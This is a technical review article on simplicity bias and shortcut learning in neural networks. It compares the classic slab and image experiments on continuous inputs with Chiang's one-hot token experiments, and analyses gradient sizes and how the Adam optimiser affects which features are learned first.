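# Simplicity bias and shortcut reliance in language models with discrete token inputs

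## Simplicity bias, shortcuts and discrete tokens

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to use simple features or rules when more complex ones would predict as well or better. Researchers first measured it on networks with continuous inputs, such as the pixel values of an image. Language models instead take sequences of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the bias is as strong with tokens, a language model could learn to base its answers on one incidental word and ignore the rest of the sentence, and ordinary testing might not reveal it.

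### Training, features and shortcuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. To train a classifier, engineers collect examples and their correct answers, called labels. A program runs the network on some of the examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct labels. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands of times. The procedure has no information about why a label is correct, so it can reinforce any rule that lowers the loss.

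A hypothetical classifier is trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative, using 500 reviews of each kind. By an accident of data collection, 400 of the positive reviews contain a date and none of the negative ones do. The rule "positive if there is a date, negative otherwise" then classifies 900 of the 1,000 reviews correctly without using the reviewers' opinions. The numbers are invented, but the situation is fairly realistic. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, deliberately added dates to training texts to test whether language models would come to rely on them. They also list leftover markup, templated prompts and metadata as ways for stray tokens to get into real datasets by accident.

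A feature is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label. Here the presence of a date is one feature and the reviewer's opinion is another. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) rates features on two scales from earlier work. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature agrees with the label, which is 90% for the date and, if the labels are accurate, 100% for the opinion. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature and use it. The date is probably more available because one token is enough to detect it, while identifying the opinion can depend on negation, sarcasm or a change of mind in the last paragraph.

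The date is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link can fail elsewhere. The opinion is a robust feature, which determines the label and keeps predicting it when the data change. A spurious token is a single token whose presence is a spurious feature. Mateos Salles and colleagues define this formally using conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the token is known to be present. Every review with a date is positive, so the date leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. A word like "the", which occurs equally in both classes, leaves 1 bit. On their definition, a token is spurious for a label if it leaves far less uncertainty than the tokens outside the spurious set, but "wonderful" might also meet this definition. They acknowledge that some such links are meaningful and confine their study to tokens unrelated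 to the task, but choosing those tokens requires a judgement about meaning, which can't be made from entropy alone.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as rules that do well on the usual test set but fail on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training set. The usual test set is a random portion of the same data, held out from training, so the spurious feature still predicts the label there. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with this arrangement but dropped to guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned location. Similarly, the date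 rule would score about 90% on a random test split but 50% on a balanced set of reviews without dates, because it would call every one of them negative.

### Why a preference for simple rules can help

Most of the literature before 2020 treated simplicity bias as beneficial. Large networks have enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet on real data they usually predict new examples well, and a preference for simple rules is one of the standard explanations. A rule that fits 1,000 reviews using a few regularities is simpler than a function that memorises each one, and it is more likely to hold for a new review.

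*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a trained network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the labels. A rule p takes L(p) bits to write down, plus D(p) bits for each example because its predictions are imperfect, so the total for N examples is L(p) + N·D(p). A shortcut has a smaller L but a larger D than the robust rule, so the robust rule gives the shorter total description only when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the opinion rule takes 900 more bits to write down than the date rule but needs 0.3 fewer bits per review, the switch comes at 3,000 reviews. Below that number, the bias favours the shortcut. The bias can also protect against a very elaborate rule that exploits peculiarities of the training data, by favouring a robust rule of moderate complexity, but too much data can then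 tip the balance towards the elaborate rule. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on modified images of handwritten digits, so whether it fits text is still an open question.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* that the theoretical case for preferring simplicity holds on average over tasks, so the preference can still be harmful on particular tasks.

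### From text to vectors

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a number, say 4,071. We can write this number as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in place 4,071 and zeros everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights. Because all entries but one are zero, the multiplication selects one column of the matrix. That column is the token's embedding, a continuous vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

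Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the embeddings through a stack of layers. An attention layer mixes information between positions by computing, for each position, how strongly to weight the others and then adding up their vectors with those weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. In Teney and colleagues' notation, it replaces x with W′φ(Wx + b) + b′, where the W's and b's are learned and φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number. Without φ and a similar nonlinearity inside attention, the model would be little more than a linear function. For classification, a small final layer turns one of the resulting vectors into a score for each label.

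Training usually comes in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text by predicting the next token or, in masked language modelling, hidden tokens from the rest of the sentence. Fine-tuning then continues training on a specific task, such as the film reviews. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which adapts a model by training far fewer weights than it contains. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction BA, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. Only A and B change during training. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the engineer chooses. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. In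 the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, the square attention matrices have width 12,288, or about 151 million weights each, while a rank-one correction to one of them has 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried.

At rank one, A has a single row, so Ax is one number, and B adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. This is enough for a date detector, and it may also be enough for a classifier that relies on sentiment, if the pretrained model already represents sentiment along some direction. So the small size of the correction does not by itself show which rule LoRA will favour. The answer has some practical importance because LoRA is widely used. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes it as the standard way to customise large language models and counts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters on public sites,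 which people often download and use after at most a quick check.

### Whether the bias carries over

For continuous inputs, simplicity and robustness both have geometric meanings. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simple if it can separate the classes with a straight boundary or one with few linear pieces. Robustness is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, because when the margin is small, a small disturbance can push an example across the boundary. Other measurements also depend on small changes. For example, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, gradually blend one image into another and record how much the network's output changes along the way.

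Text has no such gradual changes, because a token is either present or absent. The smallest edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. That edit can be harmless, or it can reverse the meaning, as adding "not" can. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, noted that the earlier studies had used continuous inputs, and asked what a spurious feature does when inputs are discrete.

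There are good reasons to expect the same bias in language models. After the embedding step, a language model computes with continuous vectors, and gradient descent adjusts its weights as it does in an image model. A rule that depends on one token is also about as simple as a rule can be. Chiang makes a version of this argument by splitting a sentence into the presence of certain tokens and the context around them. The context has far more dimensions, so a network with a simplicity bias should rely on the tokens even when only the context predicts the label perfectly.

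Frequency adds to this. Suppose a very plain classifier gives each vocabulary item a weight and sums the weights of the tokens in a review to get the probability p that the review is positive. With y equal to 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, the gradient for a token's weight is p − y if the token is present and exactly zero if it is absent. At the start every p is 0.5. The date occurs in 400 positive reviews, so its average gradient over the 1,000 examples is −0.2. If the word "dull" occurs in 20 reviews, all negative, its average gradient is 0.01. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the date's weight twenty times as far in the first step, although "dull" is the token that says something about the film. (Optimisers that rescale the step for each weight narrow this gap.)

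Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) also provide some direct evidence in *Trapped by simplicity*. They trained transformers on strings of zeros and ones with random errors, and attribute many of the models' failures to a preference for functions simpler than the correct one. For ordinary text, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that specific words, sentence patterns or style can each predict the same example, so the loss falls once the model learns the easiest of them.

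The case against carry-over is less familiar, but parts of it seem strong. The geometric picture does not apply to one-hot vectors, because any two of them are the same distance apart and a linear function can give each one any score. For example, a rule that assigns odd-numbered months to one class and even-numbered months to the other needs eleven cuts if the months are points on a line, but only one flat boundary if they are one-hot vectors. A definition of simplicity based on linear pieces therefore cannot rank one single-token rule as simpler than another, however arbitrary the rules are.

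Most tokens are also rare and carry little information on their own. In the unmodified IMDB film reviews, a standard dataset, Mateos Salles and colleagues found that most tokens leave the label highly uncertain, even among those that occur in at least 50 reviews. Clean data may therefore contain few one-token shortcuts worth learning. The bit strings of Peters and colleagues differ from text in this respect because they have only two symbols, both common. Also, if pretraining has already made sentiment easy for a model to extract, the date loses much of its advantage before fine-tuning begins.

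The effect of discrete tokens on simplicity bias is hard to isolate, because changing the form of the input usually means changing the network too. Paren gave the same artificial data to a plain MLP as one vector and to a transformer as a sequence of tokens, and found a stronger simplicity bias in the transformer. But the transformer had roughly 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and its learning rate and regularisation were also different, so the tokens may have contributed little to the stronger bias.

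### Four meanings of "simple"

Much of the disagreement about simplicity bias is over what "simple" means. Paren lists half a dozen definitions and finds no consensus. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Experimenters could at least say what the features were in data they had built. Four meanings of "simple" matter for tokens.

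- **Few linear pieces.** This is the geometric definition of Shah and colleagues, who built it into artificial data whose classes alternate in slabs along an axis. More slabs require more pieces.
- **Few input positions.** A rule is simple if its output depends on few tokens. The usual measure is average sensitivity, the expected number of positions at which a single change would alter the output.
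- **Easy to decode.** A feature is simple if a small additional model can read it off the network's internal vectors. Minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of those vectors, puts a number on this. The result depends on the network and its pretraining, so the same feature can be hard for one model and easy for another.
- **Frequently seen.** A feature is simple to learn if it turns up in many training examples, as the date does in the gradient calculation.

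Paren expects these definitions to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. Controlled experiments tend to use such functions, so the definitions can disagree there. A date that occurs in 3 reviews out of 10,000 is simple by every definition except frequency. "Contains exactly one of the words *funny* and *sad*" depends on only two words, but no single straight boundary captures it if the input records only which words are present. Whether a review is favourable overall can depend on dozens of tokens and still be easy to decode from a well-pretrained model.

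## Continuous inputs: networks that use only the simplest feature

The best-known evidence of simplicity bias comes from datasets in which researchers set the complexity of each feature. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which many features each predict the label perfectly, and checked which of them a trained network used. In nearly every case the network used only the simplest feature, although combining them all would have made it harder to fool.

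### Features with a known number of pieces

Each input in the main experiments is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a separate feature. In a linear block, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. A noisy linear block is the same except that a fraction p of the examples fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their class. The best classifier gets half of those right by chance, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% when p is 0.1. In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate across k separate intervals. With three slabs, the negatives lie in the middle interval and the positives in the outer two.

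To reach the best possible accuracy using one block alone, a classifier needs one linear piece if the block is linear and k − 1 pieces if it has k slabs. A 5-slab feature therefore needs four pieces and a 7-slab feature needs six.

One dataset combines a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combines a five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated the data before training, so each number the network received was a mixture of all 50 features.

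### The randomisation test

Accuracy alone can't show which features a network uses here, because they all predict the same label. So after training, Shah and colleagues randomised some of the features to break their link to the label. In every test example, they replaced each randomised feature's value with one drawn from the dataset regardless of the label, and left the label and the other features unchanged.

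They randomised the simplest feature, the linear one, and separately randomised all the others together. If a network took a majority vote over all 50 features, randomising the linear one would hardly matter, because the other 49 would outvote it, but randomising those 49 would ruin the network's predictions. A network that uses only the linear feature would show the opposite pattern.

The results below are AUC scores, which measure how well a network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one about 0.5.

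| Training data | AUC with the simplest feature randomised | AUC with all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One linear, 249 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 49 7-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 249 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit joined to a photograph | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The first four rows are for networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. Convolutional and recurrent networks gave the same result on the 50-feature data. Scrambling the complex features did not change even the confidence of the predictions, so a network could be sure of its answer while dozens of predictive features indicated a different one. The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

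The dataset in the last row is closer to real images. Each picture joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. Four standard image networks based their answers on the digit and ignored the photograph, and other pairs of digits and photographs gave the same result. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

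In all of these cases, the simple feature is at least as predictive as the others, so ignoring the others does not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where it does, by combining a noisy linear feature that allows 95% accuracy with 49 7-slab features that each allow 100%. Even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each of six network sizes, test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomising all 49 7-slab features left accuracy in that range, while randomising the linear feature reduced it to 50%. This is probably the paper's most surprising result, because the networks were less accurate than they could have been even on the distribution they were trained on.

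Shah and colleagues found the same exclusive reliance when the data had only one complex feature, a 7-slab feature, alongside one linear feature. Changing the optimiser, activation function or scale of the initial weights made no difference, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The initial weights had some effect. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on slabs alone, then blended its weights with random ones and continued training on data that also had a linear feature. If the slab network contributed up to half of the blend, the final network used only the linear feature. With a larger share, the final network still relied partly on the slabs, but even the unblended slab network came to use the linear feature as well. This experiment is the most relevant to fine-tuning, and it suggests that learning the complex feature first weakens the bias without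 removing it.

### Why gradient descent favours the linear feature

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result, for data simple enough to follow by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first coordinate x₁ equals y. The second is a 3-slab feature: x₂ is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units,

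f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights vⱼ are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the wᵢⱼ, which start out tiny. The loss for an example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so it disappears once y·f(x) reaches 1.

As long as every example has some loss, a step of size η changes wᵢⱼ by ηvⱼ times the average of y·xᵢ over all examples, with those on which unit j is inactive counted as zero. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1 and a unit is active on about half of the examples, so each step adds about ηvⱼ/2 to its weight. The slab coordinate contributes nothing on negative examples, and its +1s and −1s cancel on positive ones. After t steps, the linear weight is about tηvⱼ/2 and y·f(x) is about tη/4. After roughly 4/η steps, the loss is near zero and the slab weight has barely changed.

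The theorem makes this precise. With high probability, the weights end up at

|w₁ⱼ| ≈ (2/√k)(1 − c/√log d) and |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) · log d)),

where c is a constant. The weight on the linear coordinate is larger than the one on the slab by a factor of at least about √d, and the test error is tiny.

The cancellation happens because −1 and +1 share a weight. A one-hot vector would give each value its own weight, so this argument does not directly apply to Chiang's later, discrete version of the experiment.

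The proof also needs an enormous d. As the conference's meta-review of Shah and colleagues' paper noted, one lemma requires d to exceed e^6400, a number with about 2,780 digits, even with an unrealistically large step size of 1. The theorem's main statement includes this condition only indirectly, through the allowed step size. The calculation still helps explain why the linear weight grows first, but the evidence for networks of practical size is experimental.

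A year earlier, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, had followed the order of learning in deeper networks on ordinary images. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.) They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the label, the measure is

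μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

Here I(F; Y) is the information, in bits, that the network's prediction gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the information it adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction.

When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 74% to 80% of the network's information about the label, across three image tasks and one artificial task. For a comparison classifier that performed equally well but made its errors at random, the share was between 2% and 52%. As training continued, μ levelled off and did not fall, so the network kept the linear part and added to it. The pattern was similar when small convolutional networks replaced the linear classifier, although the phases were less distinct.

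These networks did go on to learn complex features. In one task, sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into the first five classes and the last five, the best linear classifier is only about 58% accurate, while an 18-layer network eventually exceeded 90%. The loss that remains after a network learns the simple rule may explain the difference from Shah and colleagues' data. When a simple feature is fully predictive, almost no loss remains, so the gradient is too small to change the network much further.

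This explanation works less well for the noisy feature, which gives only 95% accuracy on its own and so leaves some loss. The networks reduced that loss largely by memorising ambiguous examples, reaching between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data. Only about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples were ambiguous, which may have been too few to make a slab easier to learn than the individual exceptions.

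### What it costs in margin

Relying on one feature leaves the network with a small margin. In the 50-feature data, the nearest positive and negative values of each feature are 0.2 apart, so a boundary that uses only the linear feature can be no more than 0.1 from the closest possible examples. Two examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every feature, which puts them at least 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4, apart. A boundary that used all 50 features could therefore stay about 0.7 away from every example. The largest possible margin grows with the square root of the number of features, but the trained networks' margin did not grow with it.

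Shah and colleagues confirmed the weakness by computing universal perturbations, each a single small change that causes errors when added to any input. The linear feature accounted for 99.6% of the perturbation on the data with a linear feature and 5-slabs, and the digit accounted for 99.3% on the joined images. Different kinds of network trained on the same artificial data had nearly the same perturbation, as expected if they had all learned the same feature.

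Two standard remedies did not fix this. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps when they make different mistakes. On data with only 5-slabs, the networks happened to learn different slabs, and an ensemble of ten raised accuracy from about 75% to roughly 95%. When the data combined perfectly predictive 7-slabs with a noisy linear feature that allowed only 75% accuracy on its own, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member had learned the linear feature and made the same errors.

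Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed examples, widened the margin by making the network combine several simple features, but the complex features still had no influence. In a dataset with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, the 5-slabs alone allow a margin of 0.30, and all twenty features together allow 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer withstood perturbations of up to 0.25. At 0.30 and beyond, where they would have needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

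### The reviewers' objection

Public reviewers of the paper by Shah and colleagues praised the datasets but objected to the breadth of the claims. One reviewer noted that a failure on constructed data is unsurprising, because for any bias one can construct data on which it does harm. Another objected that Shah and colleagues said simplicity bias "explains" problems such as adversarial vulnerability when they had only demonstrated it on toy distributions, and lowered the score after their reply. A reviewer also questioned the assumption that the digits were simpler than the photographs, which is intuitive but had not been measured.

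The meta-reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper favoured publication but asked for more caution. The reviewer wrote that there was no evidence of the bias harming networks trained on natural images, and that it was unclear whether a feature of such an image would be a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter.

The objection is right about how far the results generalize, but it is less damaging to the finding itself. We can know that some dataset must defeat a given bias without knowing which one, or that standard training would ignore 249 perfectly predictive features in favour of one. The artificial data can't show whether features compete in this way in real data.

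### From artificial features to real images

Morwani and colleagues addressed the missing definition by replacing named features with directions in the input space. Let P be a projection that keeps only a few directions of an input, and let P⊥ keep the rest. A network f has their form of simplicity bias if

f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x)

for any two inputs x and x′, and if a new network trained only on the P⊥ part is also accurate. This extends the randomisation test to data in which nobody has labelled the features. The network's answer hardly changes when the rest of the input comes from a different example, although that rest would have been enough to predict the label.

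Their main theorem concerns data whose coordinates are independent given the label. Only one coordinate, the linear one, separates the classes with a single cut, but at least one other separates them perfectly with a more complicated boundary. If training converges, a network with one hidden layer of infinite width ends up depending on the linear coordinate alone, however many others there are. The theorem allows a far broader range of distributions than Shah and colleagues' does. However, it requires the classes to be at least 2 apart on the linear coordinate, while its conditions put them at most 1 apart on any other. The simple feature is therefore also the better separated one, so the network's reliance on it is less unreasonable.

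The proof builds on an earlier result that such networks converge to a classifier with the largest possible margin. Here, the margin is the size of the network's output on the worst example when the total size of the weights is limited. A network can maximise this while its boundary passes close to the data, so the result does not contradict the finding of Shah and colleagues, which concerns a different margin.

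Morwani and colleagues froze a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers it produces for each picture. On binary Imagenette, a two-class set of photographs, accuracy was 93.1%. It fell to 89.9% when they swapped everything except one direction between pictures, and to 49.5% when they swapped only that direction. With ten classes, accuracy was 79.5%, and keeping ten directions was enough to preserve 75.9%.

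The neglect was less complete here than with the artificial data, since the outputs shifted by a quarter or more. These figures are also easy to over-interpret, because any purely linear two-class classifier depends on exactly one direction, and that direction can blend colour, shape and background. A network can therefore pass this test while using many features that a person would name. The stronger evidence is the accuracy of a second network that used only the leftover directions.

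Morwani and colleagues used that redundancy to train a second network on the remaining directions, then averaged it with the first. On binary Imagenette, the share of non-overlapping mistakes rose from 3.9% for two ordinary networks to 21.2%, and the averaged pair was more robust to random noise. This procedure forces the second network to learn something different from the first, unlike the ordinary ensembles that failed on the slabs.

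*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that the bias is present even without the structural assumptions about the dataset used in earlier theory, by analysing the early part of training, when the weights are still small. At this level of generality, the proof does not identify which features the network learns.

Whether the bias does harm on natural images seems to depend on the test. Chang and colleagues strengthened it in CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, by smoothing the activation function or rescaling values inside the network. They called a model simpler if it responded more to gradual variation across an image than to fine detail. With a stronger bias, a ResNet-50 version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 improved from 90.2% to 92.3% on one newer test set for the same classes, and from 86.0% to 87.2% on another. On camera-trap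 photographs of wild animals, strengthening the bias less worked best.

The same change that helped on the newer CIFAR test sets cut the ResNet-50 model's accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6% under a standard attack that uses the model's gradients to find harmful pixel changes. This drop agrees with Shah and colleagues' argument about small margins. The gain on the newer sets seems to contradict their warning about distribution shift, but the two are compatible because those sets contain different pictures of the same classes and do not deliberately reverse a feature the model had relied on.

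## One-hot inputs: a frequent feature against a sparse one

*On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining* (Chiang, 2023), the published version of the 2021 paper, tests simplicity bias on discrete inputs with a small artificial task built from one-hot vectors. The spurious feature is common, while each value of the robust feature is rare. Networks learned the spurious feature first. In the worst case, they took 19 times as long to reach full accuracy as when that feature carried no information.

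### The data

The network receives two one-hot vectors joined end to end. The robust feature, X₂, takes each of d₂ values with equal probability. The label Y is −1 for the first half of these values and +1 for the second half, so X₂ always determines the label. The spurious feature, X₁, has only two values and matches the label with probability 1 − ν.

To generate an example, a program first draws X₂, which determines the label. If X₂ is one of the 2νd₂ values in the middle of the list, the program chooses X₁ by a coin toss. Otherwise it sets X₁ to match the label. With d₂ = 500 and ν = 0.04, X₁ is random for 40 values of X₂ and correct for the other 460. The coin toss is wrong half the time, so a classifier that uses only X₁ is 96% accurate.

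X₁ stands for the incidental token and X₂ for its context, with each possible context reduced to a single symbol. When ν is 0.5, the middle covers the whole list and X₁ is pure noise, so these runs serve as a control.

Chiang's 2021 version instead describes the labels as depending on whether the index of X₂ is odd or even, but its table of results is the same. As with the odd- and even-numbered months, the order of one-hot values doesn't affect a linear network, so this change makes no difference as long as the same share of values has a random X₁.

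### The delay

Chiang trained linear networks with one, two or three layers. Several layers with no nonlinear function between them still compute a linear function, so depth only changes how training reaches that function. Each batch contained newly drawn examples. Every 25 iterations, Chiang checked whether the weights would classify the whole distribution correctly, and counted a network as converged after five perfect checks in a row. The table gives the average number of iterations over 25 runs.

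| Layers | d₂ | ν = 0.04 | ν = 0.10 | ν = 0.25 | ν = 0.50 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3,680 | 2,664 | 1,420 | 306 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,466 | 3,789 | 1,952 | 330 |
| 1 | 500 | 11,127 | 7,912 | 4,321 | 576 |
| 2 | 50 | 691 | 530 | 352 | 141 |
| 2 | 100 | 945 | 677 | 428 | 156 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,953 | 1,279 | 772 | 392 |
| 3 | 50 | 302 | 242 | 179 | 106 |
| 3 | 100 | 431 | 317 | 214 | 128 |
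| 3 | 500 | 792 | 550 | 399 | 367 |

A stronger spurious link slowed convergence in every row. With 500 values and one layer, the number of iterations to convergence rose from 576 in the control to 11,127 at ν = 0.04. With three layers it rose only from 367 to 792, and at ν = 0.25 the difference from the control was smaller than the spread between runs.

The time any learner needs to see 500 different values explains only a small part of the delay. The one-layer control network also had to learn all 500, and it did so in 576 iterations. The remaining 10,500 or so iterations are the effect of giving the network a feature that is right 96% of the time.

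During much of that time, accuracy stayed at about 1 − ν, which is what X₁ alone can achieve. Chiang also tracked the overall weight on each input in the two-layer networks by multiplying the layers together. The weights on X₁ grew faster at first, and accuracy reached 100% only when the weights on the middle values of X₂ had overtaken those on X₁. Even then, the average weight on X₁ was larger than the average over all values of X₂.

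This pattern results from how the data are built. For a middle value, X₁ is wrong in half of the examples, so the weight on that value must be large enough to outweigh X₁. For an outer value, X₁ is always right, so the network classifies the example correctly even if the weight on X₂ is close to zero.

### The first gradient step

Chiang attributes the effect of d₂ to the learning signal from X₂ being sparser when X₂ has more values. We can make this exact for a one-layer network whose weights start at zero. Let f be the network's score and log(1 + e^(−y·f)) the loss. At the start, f is 0 for every example, so the gradient for the weight on input entry xⱼ is −½ times the average of y·xⱼ.

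Each value of X₁ occurs in half of the examples. Among those, the label has the expected sign with probability 1 − ν and the opposite sign with probability ν, so the average of y·xⱼ has size (1 − 2ν)/2. Each value of X₂ occurs in only one example in d₂, but always with the same label, which gives an average of size 1/d₂. The gradients therefore have these sizes:

X₁: (1 − 2ν)/4  X₂: 1/(2d₂)  ratio: (1 − 2ν)·d₂/2

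For ν = 0.04 and d₂ = 500, the ratio is 230. The arithmetic is the same as for the date and the word "dull" in the film reviews.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found the same factor in an even simpler task. Their robust feature is a single number equal to the label, and their spurious feature agrees with the label with probability p. The first step of gradient descent changes the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which equals 1 − 2ν here. To test the effect of frequency separately, they made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. Duplication adds no new points, so it doesn't move the best possible boundary, but networks trained on the unbalanced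 set still relied more on the spurious feature.

The gradients change once the network has learned X₁. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) showed that when a spurious feature is right with probability λ, the best score based on it alone is ±ln(λ/(1 − λ)). In Chiang's task λ is 1 − ν, so at ν = 0.04 the score is about ±3.2. The loss on the outer values is then small, and the gradient for each of their weights falls to 2ν (8%) of its initial size.

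The gradient does not fall for the middle values of X₂, because the error is 0.96 when X₁ is wrong and 0.04 when it is right, which averages to 0.5, the same as at the start. Averaged over all values of X₂, the gradient falls to 4ν(1 − ν), or about 15%, of its starting value, the factor that Qiu and colleagues derived for the slowdown in learning a robust feature. In Chiang's task, the whole reduction occurs at values of X₂ for which X₁ already gives the right answer. The remaining errors are corrected slowly because the weights for the middle values have to exceed about 3.2, whereas in the control they only have to outweigh some noise.

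### What Adam changes

The ratio of 230 explains which feature the network learns first, but we can't use it to predict the iteration counts, because Chiang trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Adam keeps running averages of the weight's gradient, m, and its squared gradient, v, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. If every gradient for a weight were 230 times as large, both m and √v would grow by that factor and the step would be unchanged.

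Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient. In that step, the weight on X₁ moves as far as the weight on any value of X₂ that occurs in the batch. The table also shows that the gradient ratio predicts the delay poorly. Going from 50 to 500 values at ν = 0.04 multiplies the ratio by ten, but the one-layer slowdown relative to the control grows only from 12-fold to 19-fold.

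Weights for rare values still move more slowly under Adam. Suppose a value of X₂ appears in a fraction q of the batches and produces a gradient of size g each time. Then m averages qg, while √v is about √q·g, so the weight moves at about √q times the speed it would have if the value appeared in every batch. If the batches are small compared with d₂, q is proportional to 1/d₂, and the time needed to reach a given weight grows with the square root of d₂. Under plain gradient descent, it would grow in proportion to d₂.

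The one-layer results agree well with this. The middle weights must climb to about ln((1 − ν)/ν), at a speed proportional to 1/√d₂, so the delay should be proportional to √d₂·ln((1 − ν)/ν). If we subtract the control count from each of the nine other one-layer results, the remainders are all within 8% of

150·√d₂·ln((1 − ν)/ν).

The constant 150 comes from fitting the table, and it presumably depends on the batch size, which Chiang does not give. A fit to nine averages is also weaker evidence than varying the optimiser would be. The formula does not fit the deeper networks, which escaped the plateau sooner, probably because all values of X₂ share the later layers. Once those shared weights have grown, a small change in the first layer has a larger effect on the output.

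Chiang found the delay using Adam, and plain gradient descent would probably have made it worse. Kingma and Ba trained a linear classifier on IMDB film reviews, representing each review by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Adam reduced the loss much faster than gradient descent with momentum, because it can make better use of rare words. On data similar to the slabs, Vasudeva and colleagues found that gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only the linear feature, while Adam used both features. Adam also did better on the worst-performing groups of examples in two image and two text datasets with known spurious features.

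### Delay or exclusion

Every configuration in the table reached 100% accuracy, so X₁ delayed the learning of X₂ but did not prevent it. In the slab experiment with a noisy linear feature, by contrast, networks stayed at about 95% on test data. One likely reason for the difference is that Chiang's networks got new examples in every batch, so they could keep reducing the loss only by learning X₂, whereas the slab networks could memorise the ambiguous examples. X₂ was also easier to learn than the slab feature because it needed no nonlinear boundary.

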